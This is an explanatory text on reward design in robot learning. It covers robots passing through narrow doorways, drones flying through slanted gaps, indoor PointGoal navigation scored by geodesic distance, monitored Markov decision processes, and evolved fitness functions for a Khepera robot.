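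The rules let the robots touch the walls. Human drivers approached a door at a slight angle, let one side of the robot touch the frame, and turned while in contact. The robot's existing path planner searched only for routes without contact and never got the robot through.

The new policy receives an occupancy map, an 80 by 80 grid of 10 cm cells that covers 8 by 8 metres and stays centred on the robot. A cell holds 0 if it is known to be free and 1 if it is occupied or unknown. A doorway is about eight cells wide, but the robot has only 2 to 7 cm to spare in total, less than one cell. The map can show where the door is, but it is too coarse to show whether the robot is about to hit the frame. The robot has no contact sensors, so to help it detect contact, the policy also receives its forward speed, its roll, pitch and yaw, and how fast these angles are changing, for each of the last five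 0.1-second steps.

The reward depends on two markers that exist only in the simulator, one at the entrance to the doorway and one at the exit. The robot starts somewhere in front of the door, possibly well off to one side, and its first target is the entrance marker. Once it comes within 0.5 metres of that marker, the exit marker becomes the target. The reward at each step is

r = 1.5v − 0.1h − 0.05a − 0.75t − 0.001s − 0.25b

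Here v is the speed towards the current target. The other terms are penalties for heading error relative to the target (h), turning speed (a), roll and pitch (t), differences from earlier actions (s), and driving backwards (b). Tidd and colleagues tuned the weights by trial and error, judging them by how often the robot succeeded.

The main reward term is speed towards a marker, which adds up over time to the distance gained, so a robot that stands still earns nothing from it. If only the exit marker counted, a robot starting to one side would earn reward for driving into the wall next to the door, as with the beacon on the grid. With both markers, each leg is close to a clear straight line, and the robot arrives roughly facing the opening. One stored bit records whether the target has switched, like the crossing bit on the grid. The policy doesn't receive this bit and has to work out from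 the map what to do next.

The penalties are small enough that the policy still takes penalized actions when they lead to progress. It learned to touch the frame with one corner, reverse and try again when the robot pitched up, and wiggle when the robot was stuck halfway.

Tidd and colleagues trained a second policy that chooses at each step between the gap policy and the robot's existing controllers. It receives the same kind of inputs as the gap policy, plus the position of a goal. Its reward is 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one, whether or not the robot gets through the doorway. Markers in the simulator define the gap policy as the right choice from 1.5 metres before the doorway until the robot reaches the exit.

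| How the gap policy was activated | Success in simulation (30 trials) | Success on the real robot (15 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (existing controllers only) | 0% | 0% |
| By an operator | 93% | 73% |
| By the selection policy | 63% | 40% |

Both policies were trained with perfect maps built from the simulator's own data, but tested with maps that the robot's perception software built from laser scans. In simulated trials with autonomous activation, the most common failure was that the selection policy didn't recognise the gap. Tidd and colleagues attribute this to noise in the maps. In several other trials, the robot ran out of time while alternating between the gap policy and a controller that backs away from obstacles.

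The real robot failed mainly because one of its edges caught on a protruding part of the test door and its tracks spun on the slippery floor. The simulator did not model track slip well, so this had not happened in training. Autonomous activation did worse because it often came late, leaving the robot less room to line up with the door.

In *Learning Visuo-Motor Behaviours for Robot Locomotion Over Difficult Terrain*, Tidd (2023) sets a general condition for such handovers, that a controller should take over only in states from which it can succeed. In simulations of a two-legged robot crossing a series of obstacles, controllers trained to have such states in common succeeded in 71.4% of runs, compared with 0.7% for controllers trained without this. The reward for the doorway's selection policy specified where to switch, regardless of the direction the robot was facing, and did not include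 any such condition.

Real doorways have no markers, so the robot could not compute its reward in the field or learn from catching on the frame. Tidd and colleagues instead planned to add protruding door frames and noise in the maps to the simulator. They used the gap policy in a one-hour practice run with five robots. When the planner got stuck at a narrow point in a tunnel, the operator activated the policy and the robot drove through.

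### A drone that has to tilt to fit

A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, moves sideways by tilting. If it rolls to fit through a steeply slanted gap, it also starts to slide and lose height, so it has to choose its path and tilt together. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-Body Control Through Narrow Gaps From Pixels To Action*, trained a simulated quadrotor to fly through such gaps. They modelled it as a 30 by 30 by 10 cm box. The gaps had five shapes, including a triangle and an ellipse, and were rotated at random. In the harder of two settings, most gaps had less than about twice the area of the drone's cross-section.

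The main reward is for traversing the gap. Let x be the drone's position along a line that runs straight through the wall. While the drone is close to the gap and its body touches nothing, the reward is the distance it moves forward:

x(now) − x(previous)

Further away, the robot receives a shaping reward for each reduction in its straight-line distance to the gap's centre. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that reducing this distance isn't always the right motion, and they gave the traversing reward a much larger weight. Other terms penalise large or abrupt commands and limit the speed.

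Three more terms concern the camera, which points forward from the body. Away from the wall, the drone receives a reward at every step for the number of points on the gap's edge that are in view, and a penalty if the camera points away from the gap's centre. Close to the wall, where the gap leaves the camera's view, the drone instead receives a penalty for not facing straight through the gap. Rewards like these are often called perception-aware.

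With PPO alone, the drone failed to learn to fly through most of the harder gaps. Random commands hardly ever put it in a narrow gap at the right tilt, so it rarely received the reward for getting through. Wu and colleagues also blame their smoothness and visibility terms, which discouraged the sharp tilts the drone needed to try.

They solved this by changing where training episodes began. A trajectory optimiser, given the position and shape of each gap, planned about 8,000 flights. Half the training episodes then started from a random point along one of these flights, with the planned position, velocity and tilt. From a state shortly before the gap, random variation is enough to get the drone through occasionally, and it can then learn to reach such states from further back. The drone never copies the planned commands, and the reward stays the same. A poor plan can therefore waste training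 time, but it doesn't change what counts as success. The method needs a simulator because a real drone can't start an episode in mid-roll.

### Copying the policy into one that sees pixels

This policy receives the drone's velocity and the positions of 32 points on the edge of the gap, relative to the drone's body. A real drone would not have these inputs, so Wu and colleagues used the policy as a teacher for a second policy, the student. The student receives a depth image and a mask marking which pixels belong to the gap. It also receives the roll and pitch angles, the accelerometer reading and its last command, and it has a recurrent network for memory.

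The student first learns from recorded flights by the teacher. It then flies in the simulator, and training adjusts it to match the command the teacher would have given in each situation it reaches. The student needs to fly because its mistakes take it to places the teacher would never have reached. Researchers call the whole procedure distillation.

Unlike a policy trained with a privileged critic, the student never learns from a reward, so the teacher's flying has to show any behavior the designer wants from the student. The camera terms are needed because the teacher receives the 32 points whichever way the camera faces, and without those terms it would lose nothing by looking away.

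Suppose the teacher approaches the gap with the camera pointing at a side wall. The gap slants left in half the episodes and right in the other half, and the teacher rolls the drone to match. The student gets the same image of a blank wall each time. If training minimises the squared error, the student learns the average of the two commands, which keeps the drone level and fits neither gap. Further training doesn't help, and memory helps only if the gap was in view earlier.

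In tests, the student succeeded in 97.6% of flights in the easier setting and 93.6% in the harder one when the teacher's reward included the camera terms. Without them, it succeeded in 89.1% and 84.7%. Wu and colleagues removed all three terms together, so it's unclear which of them mattered. They also tried reinforcement learning directly from images, with the same total training time as both stages of their method combined. This succeeded in only 5.2% and 1.8% of flights, partly because rendering images made each simulated step far slower.

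### Real gaps and onboard cameras

The 2024 drone flew only in simulation, but *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied a revised version of the method to a real drone. The policy used a mask from an onboard camera, the roll and pitch angles and the previous command, but no measurement of position or velocity. The drone was 10 cm high and the gap was 20 by 60 cm, which left 5 cm on either side. The drone got through in 29 of 30 flights when the gap was rolled by up to 60°, and in 27 of 30 at steeper angles.

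A glowing frame made the gap easy to detect by colour. The team also tried an unlit frame, using a neural network to find it in the image. Most flights from 2 to 4 metres away succeeded, but failures increased at longer range.

In the published weights, the traversing reward is 10 per metre over the 40 cm around the gap, so a clean crossing is worth about 4 before discounting, and the shaping reward is 0.3 per metre, or about 1.2 for an approach from 4 metres away. With the same number of simulated steps, starting episodes from planned flights raised the teacher's average success rate from about 70% to 96%.

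On a track with three gaps close together, the teacher never learned to pass the second gap without these planned starts. The drone has to slow down before that gap, which reduces its immediate progress reward. Starting beyond the difficult part let the teacher learn how much later reward it could gain by slowing down.

Once the real drone has crossed the gap, a recovery program takes over and levels it. To detect the crossing, the student network has an extra output that estimates whether the whole body has passed through. The simulator supplied the correct answers during training. In flight, the network infers this from its camera images, tilt and past commands, and the recovery program starts after four positive outputs. The touch robot on the hundred-cell floor needed a similar estimate to compute its reward, but the drone's estimate is used only to switch controllers.

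A camera term can't fix every problem with training a student to copy a teacher. When the team relaxed the speed limit of 4 metres per second, the teacher kept its high success rate, but the student fell further behind. The teacher is given its velocity, while the student has to infer it from images and gets fewer images per metre at higher speeds. The student may therefore be unsafe at speeds that the teacher can handle.

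*Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (Bianco, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trained its policy without a teacher. The simulator is differentiable, so it can calculate how a small change in each command would have changed a flight's total score. Even a failed flight therefore shows which way to correct the policy. Training took less than six minutes. The gap measured 25 by 80 cm, had lights along its edges, and swung like a pendulum. The policy succeeded in 99.3% of flights in the training simulator, 81% in a more realistic one, and 8 of 10 real flights. With so few real flights, the true success rate for them could plausibly be between about 49% and 94%. In both failures, the drone crossed too low and hit the bottom edge.

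Their reward consists of penalties. One is for distance from a goal 2 metres behind the gap. Others, weighted most heavily near the plane of the gap, are for being off-centre, tilted differently from the gap, or overlapping its frame. All are computed from the simulator's geometry, even for the policy that observes only the corners of the gap in its camera image.

When Bianco and colleagues trained PPO with the same costs and gave it the full state of the drone and the gap, it never flew the drone through. It learned to stay away from the plane of the gap, because every imprecise attempt incurred a high cost. The differentiable method found a way through under the same costs, which suggests that crossing was the better choice and PPO had failed to find it. PPO learned the task when the team started the penalties for collisions and for being off-centre near the gap at zero and raised them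 during training.

The 2026 policy by Wu and colleagues was trained only on stationary gaps, but it could follow a gap that a person moved by hand. In simulation, it failed when a moving gap stopped suddenly with the drone 1 metre away, but succeeded when the drone was 2 metres or 0.5 metres away. By contrast, Bianco and colleagues' camera-based policy for stationary gaps succeeded in only 6.6% of flights through their swinging gap, so they trained a separate policy for it.

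### Whether to pay for looking

A drone that flies cleanly through a gap has completed the task even if it never kept the gap in view. Looking at the gap is useful because it provides information for later commands, and whether the task reward already rewards this indirectly depends on what the policy receives in training. A policy that has only a camera will crash more often if it looks away, so looking already affects its return. A policy that receives the gap's position from the simulator gains nothing by looking, so the task reward can't teach it to. The 2024 comparison by Wu and colleagues used the second kind of policy, so it doesn't show that a policy trained on camera images also needs a reward for looking.

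There is evidence that a policy can learn where to point its camera without being rewarded for it. Romero, Shenai and colleagues (2025), in *Dream to Fly*, trained a racing drone directly from small colour images. The drone receives a reward of 10 for passing a gate and −4 for a collision. At all other steps, it receives the distance gained towards the next gate, minus a small penalty for fast rotation. The trained drone kept its camera on the gates, even though none of these terms depends on where the camera points.

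To test whether the drone's forward-facing camera pointed at the next gate simply because the drone was flying there, Romero and colleagues trained another policy with two extra gates at the edge of the track, which the drone could see but didn't have to pass. The reward was unchanged, but the drone now divided its view between the required gates and the extra ones. This supports their explanation that it was looking for landmarks to locate itself.

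The comparison covers one track, and racing gates don't require the drone to match a narrow gap's tilt. Training was slow, at about 240 hours, and the method had to learn both a model of the environment and a policy. PPO and another standard method learned almost nothing from the same images. The real flights reached 9 metres per second, but a computer rendered the images from the drone's position.

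Gerdpratoom, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Agile Gap Traversal*, also left out the viewing term for narrow gaps. They reward speed towards the gap's centre and, after the crossing, towards a goal beyond it. Other terms cover tilt, clearance, smooth commands and hovering at the goal. They first train a policy that is given the gap's geometry, then keep only its critic to help train the camera policy. The camera policy learns from the reward and doesn't copy any commands. It flew a real drone using masks rendered online. However, the drone has two cameras and also receives the goal's position, so it depends less on pointing one camera well.

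Bianco and colleagues included a viewing term, with a weight of 0.7 for camera policies and zero for policies that know the full state. They evidently added it for the sensor rather than for the task. It can still conflict with the task because, as written, it has the same weight at every distance, including after the crossing. The gap is then behind the drone, so facing forward incurs the maximum penalty, 0.7 per second, which the penalty for distance from the goal has to outweigh.

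The 2024 system rewards the drone for every step that the gap is in view, so the drone can collect reward by hovering in front of the gap, much as the robot on the grid did by standing at the wall. The large reward for traversing the gap has to outweigh this. The 2026 version instead gives the drone 0.15 times the change in how well its camera lines up with the gap, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. This adds up to at most 0.3 before discounting, however long the drone hovers, compared with about 4 for the crossing.

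Rewarding changes resembles potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Exact potential-based shaping would not help here, because the teacher gains nothing by looking at the gap under the task reward alone. The 2026 term does change the best policy, because it stops 0.6 metres before the gap and the drone keeps the reward it has gained by facing the gap at that point. The effect is small and limited.

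Another option would be to hide from the teacher any gap points outside the camera's view. The task reward would then encourage the teacher to look at the gap, but the teacher would need memory and face much of the difficulty its privileged inputs were meant to remove.

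## Indoor navigation scored with a map the agent never sees

A drone in front of a gap can usually see the opening it has to fly through, but an agent looking for a spot on the far side of a house often can't see its route, which runs through rooms it hasn't entered. The straight line to the target may also cross several walls. Researchers study this problem as PointGoal navigation, in which a simulator places the agent at a random point in an unfamiliar building and gives it coordinates to reach, such as 5 metres north and 10 metres east. The agent has no map, but it receives camera or depth images and its position and heading relative to its starting point. At each step it can move forward 0.25 metres, turn 10° to either side, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 0.2 metres of the target.

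### Paying for progress along the walkable route

Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019), in *DD-PPO*, trained agents for this task on 3D scans of real buildings. The simulator holds the whole floor plan, so it can compute the geodesic distance to the target, which is the length of the shortest path the agent could walk. The reward for each step is

r = −Δd − 0.01

where Δd is the change in geodesic distance. A forward step along the shortest path reduces the distance by 0.25 and so earns 0.24, while a turn costs 0.01. At the end of the episode, the agent also receives 2.5 × SPL. SPL stands for "success weighted by path length", and it is also the usual score for comparing agents:

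SPL = S × l / max(l, p)

Here S is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it didn't, l is the length of the shortest path, and p is the length of the path the agent took.

Straight-line distance would mislead this agent, as the beacon misled the robot on the grid. Suppose the agent and the target are directly opposite each other on either side of a wall, each half a metre from it, and the only doorway is 4 metres along the wall. The straight-line distance is 1 metre and the geodesic distance is about 8. As the agent walks to the doorway, the straight-line distance rises to about 4 metres, while the geodesic distance falls to about 4. A reward for straight-line progress would therefore give the agent about −3 for this part of the walk, while the geodesic reward gives it about +4.

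The reward handles the part of the task that depends on the whole building. At every step, the simulator uses the floor plan to score the latest move with a single number. The agent only has to learn which moves tend to score well given what it senses, such as heading for a door frame when a wall blocks the direct way. The policy never receives the geodesic distance itself, which is privileged information.

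As with the maze robot's waypoint reward, pacing back and forth earns no progress reward before discounting, and here each step also subtracts 0.01. Wrong turns reduce the reward by more than the step penalty, mostly because they lower SPL. Suppose the shortest path is 10 metres and the agent first walks 3 metres into a dead end and back. The lost and regained distance cancel out. The extra steps, 24 forward and 18 to turn round, subtract 0.42. SPL falls from 1 to 10/16, or 0.625, which subtracts another 0.94.

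### Results after 2.5 billion steps

DD-PPO is a way of running the PPO training algorithm on many processors at once. With 64 of them, Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent for 2.5 billion steps in under three days. At one step per second, this would have taken 80 years. They tested their agents in buildings that were not part of the training set:

| What the agent senses or does | Success | SPL |
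|---|---|---|
| Heads straight for the target | 23% | 0.23 |
| Position and heading only | 97.3% | 0.729 |
| Position, heading and colour camera | 99.1% | 0.929 |
| Position, heading and depth camera | 99.7% | 0.969 |

The depth-camera agent in the table had the highest SPL. A version with a smaller network had the highest success rate, 99.9%, with an SPL of 0.959. On a separate set of test buildings, the agent with the highest SPL scored slightly lower, with 98.0% success and an SPL of 0.948.

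An agent with an average SPL of 0.969 can still take large detours. On a set of longer routes, more than half of the episodes were noticeably less efficient than the shortest path, and their SPL averaged 0.85. The agent did poorly where the walkable route was much longer than the straight line to the goal, although it usually arrived.

When Wijmans and colleagues added training buildings whose scans had holes and other defects, SPL in well-scanned buildings rose from 0.922 to 0.956. They suggest that the variety made the agent more robust. But in one test building, the scan was missing an entire wall, and agents that entered that spot almost never got out.

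Knowing its position and heading helped the agent more than seeing did. An agent with a colour camera but no position or heading had an SPL of 0 after 100 million steps and 0.15 after 2.5 billion. An agent with position and heading but no camera scored 0.729.

### What a floor plan in the reward can't do

The reward is computed from the shortest path through the building, but it doesn't reveal that path to the agent. Suppose the agent reaches a junction of two corridors that look the same, where one leads to the target and the other is the 3-metre dead end. Across the training buildings, each is equally likely to be on the left. A step into the right corridor earns 0.24 and a step into the wrong one loses 0.26, so going left and going right both average −0.01, and training can't teach the agent to choose correctly. If the remaining route is 10 metres, the average SPL from the junction can't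 exceed about 0.81.

Wijmans and colleagues likewise note that the shortest path, which their measure uses as its standard, may be impossible to match in a new building, and certainly is if an adversary designs it. Their agent still came close, they think because it learned regularities in how people lay out homes and offices. The results for the agent without a camera only partly support this explanation. It did well on short trips, but on routes of 20 to 25 metres its SPL was about 0.3, compared with 0.95 for the agent with a depth camera. Most of the advantage on long routes therefore came from what the agent could see.

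The reward also can't work in an unmapped building. A trained policy can still navigate there but can't use this reward to keep learning.

Some navigation rewards don't need a floor plan. In a second experiment, Wijmans and colleagues trained agents to explore by giving them a reward of 0.25 for each new one-metre cube they entered. A robot that tracks its own position could compute this reward anywhere, but the reward is for covering ground, not for reaching a target. Wijmans and colleagues also compared their agent trained with the geodesic reward to a hand-designed one that needs no reward and instead builds a map as it goes and plans a route on it. The hand-designed agent succeeded in 97.6% of episodes with an SPL of 0.92, so the geodesic reward improved on a method that already worked well.

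### Navigating without vision

The agent with no camera did well enough to raise the question of how it finds its way. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents with no camera or touch sensor, which sensed only their position and heading and knew the target's coordinates. The agents were again rewarded for geodesic progress, with a smaller penalty of 0.001 per step and a fixed bonus of 2.5 for success. Training took about 2 billion steps in 483 scanned buildings.

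In 18 new buildings, with targets up to 30 metres away and no nearly straight routes, the agents succeeded in 95.1% of episodes, with an SPL of 62.9%. For comparison, the researchers programmed a simple rule that heads for the target and follows any wall it hits until it gets past. They always gave it the better direction along the wall. It reached every target, but its SPL was 46%.

The trained agents also followed walls and spent most of each episode close to one. The reward doesn't encourage this, and its progress term favours straighter paths. Wijmans and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the agent not knowing the building's layout, since an agent that can't see has to bump into walls to find them. They tested this by training an agent in a single building, with the same coordinate system in every episode. It memorised the shortest paths and didn't follow walls, and it succeeded in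 every episode there but in none elsewhere. An agent trained in one building could learn the floor plan used to compute the reward, but one trained in hundreds, with new coordinates in each episode, had to learn a way of searching.

Searching requires memory, which a recurrent network gave these agents. When the researchers limited an agent to its latest observation, it almost never succeeded. Performance kept improving as they allowed it more history, up to about 1,000 steps, in which an agent walks about 89 metres. The memory also recorded collisions. The agent had no sensor for them, but the information was available indirectly, because a blocked agent moves less than it should. Using only the memory, a simple classifier could identify with 98% accuracy whether the last move had hit something.

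To test whether the memory also described the building, Wijmans and colleagues let one agent reach the target and copied its final memory into a second agent at the starting point. The second agent cut out the first one's detours and took shortcuts through places the first had never visited. Its SPL was 85.0%, 22 points higher than the first agent's, but that gap overstates the effect, partly because they left out episodes in which the first agent had failed. The copied memory raised SPL by 13 points over a second agent that started with an empty memory, which is a fairer comparison. It helped just as much on the way back from the target to the start. A memory from an untrained network moved along the same path gave no benefit, so the agent had learned what to record through training.

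Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from an agent's memory, covering only places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. The overlap between the drawn and actual open floor averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained agent. Some of the detail comes from the drawing network, which learned what buildings usually look like. For example, when an agent had walked along one wall, the network often drew a second wall parallel to the first. The same method gave no conclusive evidence of maps in agents with depth cameras. The researchers suspect that an agent that can see has easier ways to solve the task.

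These maps show buildings where the agent never received a reward. It learned a general method of searching and remembering from the floor plans used in training, then used that method to record each new building.

All these agents ran in simulation, and the 2023 agents had perfect position readings and moved without error. A real robot's wheels slip, and indoors it has to estimate its position. This matters a great deal because the agent without position readings did so badly. According to Wijmans and colleagues, Partsey and colleagues (2022) extended the near-perfect results to more realistic sensors and actuators.

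### Rewards that exist but go unseen

When a trained agent enters an unmapped building, each step still brings it closer to the target or takes it further away, but nobody measures the change. A monitored Markov decision process describes this situation. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) defines it as two linked processes, the environment and the monitor. The environment works as usual and produces a reward rᴱ for each action. The monitor determines whether the agent sees that reward. It has its own states, such as on and off, its own actions, such as asking for a reading, and its own reward rᴹ, which can be negative.

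At each step the agent receives rᴹ and either rᴱ or ⊥, which means "no reading". Its goal is to maximise the discounted sum of rᴱ + rᴹ, including the rᴱ values it never saw.

The simplest example is a grid of three by three cells. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and all other moves give 0. With each move, the agent can ask to see its reward, which subtracts 0.2 from its total. Without discounting, an agent that reaches the goal and asks only on its final move gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. An agent that reaches the goal without ever asking gets 1, although it sees ⊥ in place of every reward. The best policy therefore never asks, because asking gives the agent information but no extra reward. During training, asking is still worthwhile until the agent learns which cell is the goal, since it can't find out any other way.

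Ordinary learning methods handle ⊥ badly. A learner that treats it as 0 values a monitored arrival at 0.8 and an unmonitored one at 0, so it keeps asking forever. In a version of the grid with penalty cells worth −10, this learner crossed them without asking, because an unseen penalty also counted as 0. A learner that skips every step without a reading finds out only what happens under monitoring, so it also keeps asking.

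A better method keeps a table of the average reward seen for each action in each cell and uses the table whenever the reading is ⊥. Parisi and colleagues proved that learning can reach the best policy if there are finitely many states and actions, the agent can get from any state to any other, every reward is visible under some condition, and the monitor never shows a false value.

### Learning which rewards to look at

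The table works only if the agent collects the readings that fill it. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor in which this fails. The agent starts beside a small coin at the left end, and a large coin lies at the right end. Pressing a button turns on the monitor, which reduces the agent's reward by 1 for each step it is on. The best policy takes the large coin and never presses the button.

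Many exploration methods are optimistic: they assume that untried actions give high rewards and lower the estimate when the observed reward is lower. With the monitor off, the agent observes no rewards from the coins, so its estimates for both stay high. The two look equally good, so the agent always takes the nearer, small one. Pressing the button seems only to reduce its total reward, and the agent never learns otherwise.

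Parisi and colleagues separated exploration from reward. Their agent regularly picks the combination of state and action it has tried least and goes there by the quickest route it has learned, regardless of the reward it expects, so it eventually reaches the button. It explores less over time and, under similar conditions to before, its behaviour converges to the best policy. In their tests it was the only method that learned in every monitored environment, although plain optimism worked best when rewards were always visible and actions always had the same result. The proof gives no limit on how long convergence takes.

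*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* provided the first such limit in 2025 and also covered rewards that stay hidden forever. If the agent can never see what an action earns, it cannot learn which policy is best, however much experience it gets. The goal is instead the policy that would be best if every permanently hidden reward had the lowest possible value. For example, suppose one path leads to gold, another to a snake, and a third to something the agent will never see, which could be treasure or another snake. The agent should take the path to the gold, even if the third path does lead to treasure.

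Pessimism of this kind could stop an agent from looking for rewards that it could see with some effort. The algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In some, it tries to observe rewards it hasn't yet seen. In the others, it maximises return, assuming the worst about anything still unseen. With high probability, its policy is within ε of the target on all but a limited number of steps, which grows in proportion to

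|S| |A| H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ)

apart from logarithmic factors. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the maximum episode length, and ρ is the lowest probability of seeing a reward among those that are visible at all. If the rarest reading becomes ten times rarer, the limit becomes ten times larger, and the paper shows that this dependence is essentially unavoidable.

The limit is far too loose to predict training times. With γ at 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵ alone is ten billion. In practice, the researchers tuned the algorithm's settings by hand for each environment. The algorithm did better than the method from *Beyond Optimism* in 43 of 48 test environments and about equally well in the other five. In one test, the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time it was on, and the algorithm still found the right policy. It needed about 30% fewer steps when the researchers specified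 in advance how the monitor worked.

This guarantee, however, is of little use to a robot in an unmapped building. If the robot never sees a reward there, assuming the worst everywhere gives it no reason to prefer one door to another. The method also relies on counting visits to each state, so the robot can't apply what it learned in earlier buildings to a new one.

### Carrying rewards over to unmonitored places

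*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* replaces the table of rewards with a neural network, which can estimate rewards in states it has never visited. The paper tests this on a simulated robot that waters plants on a ten-by-ten grid with more than 10²¹ possible states. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one. In one experiment, it saw its rewards only in the left half of the room. The network learned from these to estimate rewards in the right half, where the robot watered plants about as well as on the left. This problem is unsolvable in the theory for tables, because nothing the robot observes rules out a different reward on the right.

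A designer could apply the same approach to PointGoal navigation by training a network in scanned buildings to estimate geodesic progress from images, then using its estimates as the reward in unscanned ones. The result would depend on how closely the new buildings resembled the old. In the next plant experiment, the researchers added cacti to the unmonitored half, with a penalty of 1 for watering one. The robot could distinguish cacti from other plants but had never seen the penalty, and it watered them about as often as the other plants. Similarly, a network trained on ordinary doorways could reward a robot for moving towards a glass wall.

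To reduce such errors, the researchers trained 500 reward networks from different random starting points. The networks agree where they have had readings and tend to disagree elsewhere. Training repeatedly draws ten of them and improves the policy against the least favourable one. In a room with several unfamiliar kinds of plant on the unmonitored side, the policy trained on a single network watered one of them about four times per episode (95% interval 0.8 to 8.0). The cautious policy watered that kind about a fifth as often and still watered familiar plants at least as much. However, disagreement between networks would not reveal a mistake they all share. Caution can also be harmful when the unfamiliar option is the right one. In a building, it could keep a robot away from an odd-looking doorway that was the only way through.

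## A wheeled robot scored by its own wheels and proximity sensors

The PointGoal agents could learn only in buildings whose floor plans were already in a simulator. A robot that computes its score from its own sensors doesn't have this limitation. Floreano and Mondada (1994) tried this on a real robot in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*. They wanted the robot to maximise "some sort of exploration measure" while avoiding obstacles. How much a robot has explored depends on where it has been, but theirs had no position sensor. They based its score only on wheel speeds and proximity readings, so that it could in principle keep assessing itself in any environment.

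The robot, a Khepera, is round and 55 mm across, with two wheels. Eight infrared sensors, six on one side and two on the other, detect objects up to 4 or 5 cm away. The robot drove in a corridor 8 to 12 cm wide that formed a closed loop, about 80 by 50 cm on the outside.

Floreano and Mondada evolved the robot's controllers instead of using reinforcement learning. Each controller was a small neural network that turned the eight readings into two wheel speeds. The robot tried 80 networks in turn, each for 80 actions of 300 milliseconds. A genetic algorithm then made the next 80 by copying the higher-scoring networks more often, mixing some of the copies and randomly changing some of their connection strengths. Evolutionary robotics researchers call the score a fitness function. The networks didn't change during their trials, so only the total score mattered, much like an undiscounted return.

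### What each factor prevents

The score for each action is

V(1 − √Δv)(1 − i)

V is the average speed of the two wheels, ignoring direction, as a fraction of the maximum. Δv is the difference between their speeds, with backward speeds counted as negative, scaled so that full speed in opposite directions gives 1. The strongest proximity reading, i, runs from 0 when nothing is near to 1 when an object is very close.

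| Behaviour | V | Δv | i | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still in the open | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 × 1 × 1 = 0 |
| Spinning on the spot in the open | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 × 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Pushing at a wall with slipping wheels | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Cruising along the corridor | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.38 |

In the last row, V is the top speed of the best evolved robots, and the other two values are illustrative. Each of the first three behaviours would score a perfect 1 if the designer left out the factor that is zero. Floreano likewise explains in *Evolutionary Mobile Robotics* that without these factors, evolution would produce robots that stand still, spin or crash.

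If the designer added the factors instead of multiplying them, standing still, spinning and pushing at a wall would each score 2, close to the 2.2 for cruising. Because of the square root, even a small steering difference, such as a Δv of 0.01, lowers the score by 10%.

### Why the robot drove laps

In the first generations, the best robots moved straight ahead at about 2 mm per second, and most of the others spun on the spot. By about the 50th generation, after roughly 33 hours, the best robots drove smoothly round the corridor without touching the walls or turning back. Further evolution only made them faster. Repeated runs gave the same result.

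The best robots never exceeded 48 mm per second, although the motors could reach 80 and the formula gives higher scores for speed. At full speed, the robot would travel 24 mm between sensor updates, while in the narrowest parts of the corridor it had only about 12 mm to spare on each side. The robots also came to drive with the six-sensor side in front, although the formula scores both directions equally. Those that drove the other way often got stuck in corners that their two rear sensors didn't detect.

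The score does not include position, distance or laps. The robot went around the corridor because of the corridor's shape. Turning back would mean running the wheels at different speeds, which lowers the score, and approaching a wall lowers it too. In a narrow loop with no dead ends, a robot that keeps going forward without turning back or approaching a wall will complete laps.

The formula doesn't require a robot to drive laps. A robot could score about as well by repeatedly driving forwards and then backwards along a straight stretch. It would lose a little speed at each reversal but wouldn't have to steer round bends. None of the best robots that Floreano and Mondada describe drove back and forth like this.

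In an open room, the same score is easy to earn by driving in wide circles. Suppose the wheels are 5 cm apart and the robot circles at a radius of 1 metre, with the outer wheel at full speed. The inner wheel then runs at about 95% of full speed, so V is 0.98 and Δv is 0.024. With no wall in range, the score is

0.98 × (1 − √0.024) ≈ 0.82

This is more than twice the corridor score in the table, yet the robot only covers the same ring of floor again and again.

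Wales, Wells and Meeden, in *Nature versus Nurture in Evolutionary Computation*, found a similar dependence on the arena in simulation. They rewarded a Khepera for fast, straight motion, penalized collisions, and tested whether it could get all the way round a labyrinth. Robots trained with only right-angle bends often turned back at the first or second bend, then turned again at the next obstacle, and so shuttled along one straight stretch. Under the same score, robots trained with bends of many angles did well in all three test labyrinths, including one with a dead end, which they had not encountered in training.

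The real Khepera's ability to avoid obstacles carried over to new surroundings. The best controllers avoided objects of various shapes and colours, in sunlight and under different lamps, and also worked on other Khepera robots. However, the robot could drive laps only where the surroundings formed a loop.

### A battery that runs out

In a second experiment, described in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada used a simpler score, V(1 − i). It had no factor for straight driving, so a robot could score well by spinning far from the walls. They gave the robot a simulated battery that lasted 50 actions, about 20 seconds. The arena measured 40 by 45 cm and had a light tower in one corner, with a black patch of floor under the light. Driving onto the patch recharged the battery instantly. Each trial ended when the battery ran out or after 150 actions.

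The network received proximity and light readings, the battery level, and a signal from a floor sensor that detected the black patch. The score contained no term for reaching the charger, and the robot scored nothing while it was there. Still, after 240 generations over ten days, the best robot crossed the arena at nearly full speed, avoided the walls, and returned to the charger shortly before its battery ran out.

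The limited lifetime made returning worthwhile. Floreano and Mondada added up the scores for all actions and always divided by 150, however long the robot had lasted. A robot that never recharges has 50 actions, so even with a perfect score of 1 for each, it gets only

50 / 150 ≈ 0.33

Suppose another robot recharges in time, spends 10 of its 150 actions on the charger and averages just 0.5 over the other 140. Its total is 70/150, or about 0.47. A robot that stayed on the charger would also last all 150 actions, but it would score 0. The best strategy is therefore to stay away from the charger as long as possible and still get back in time.

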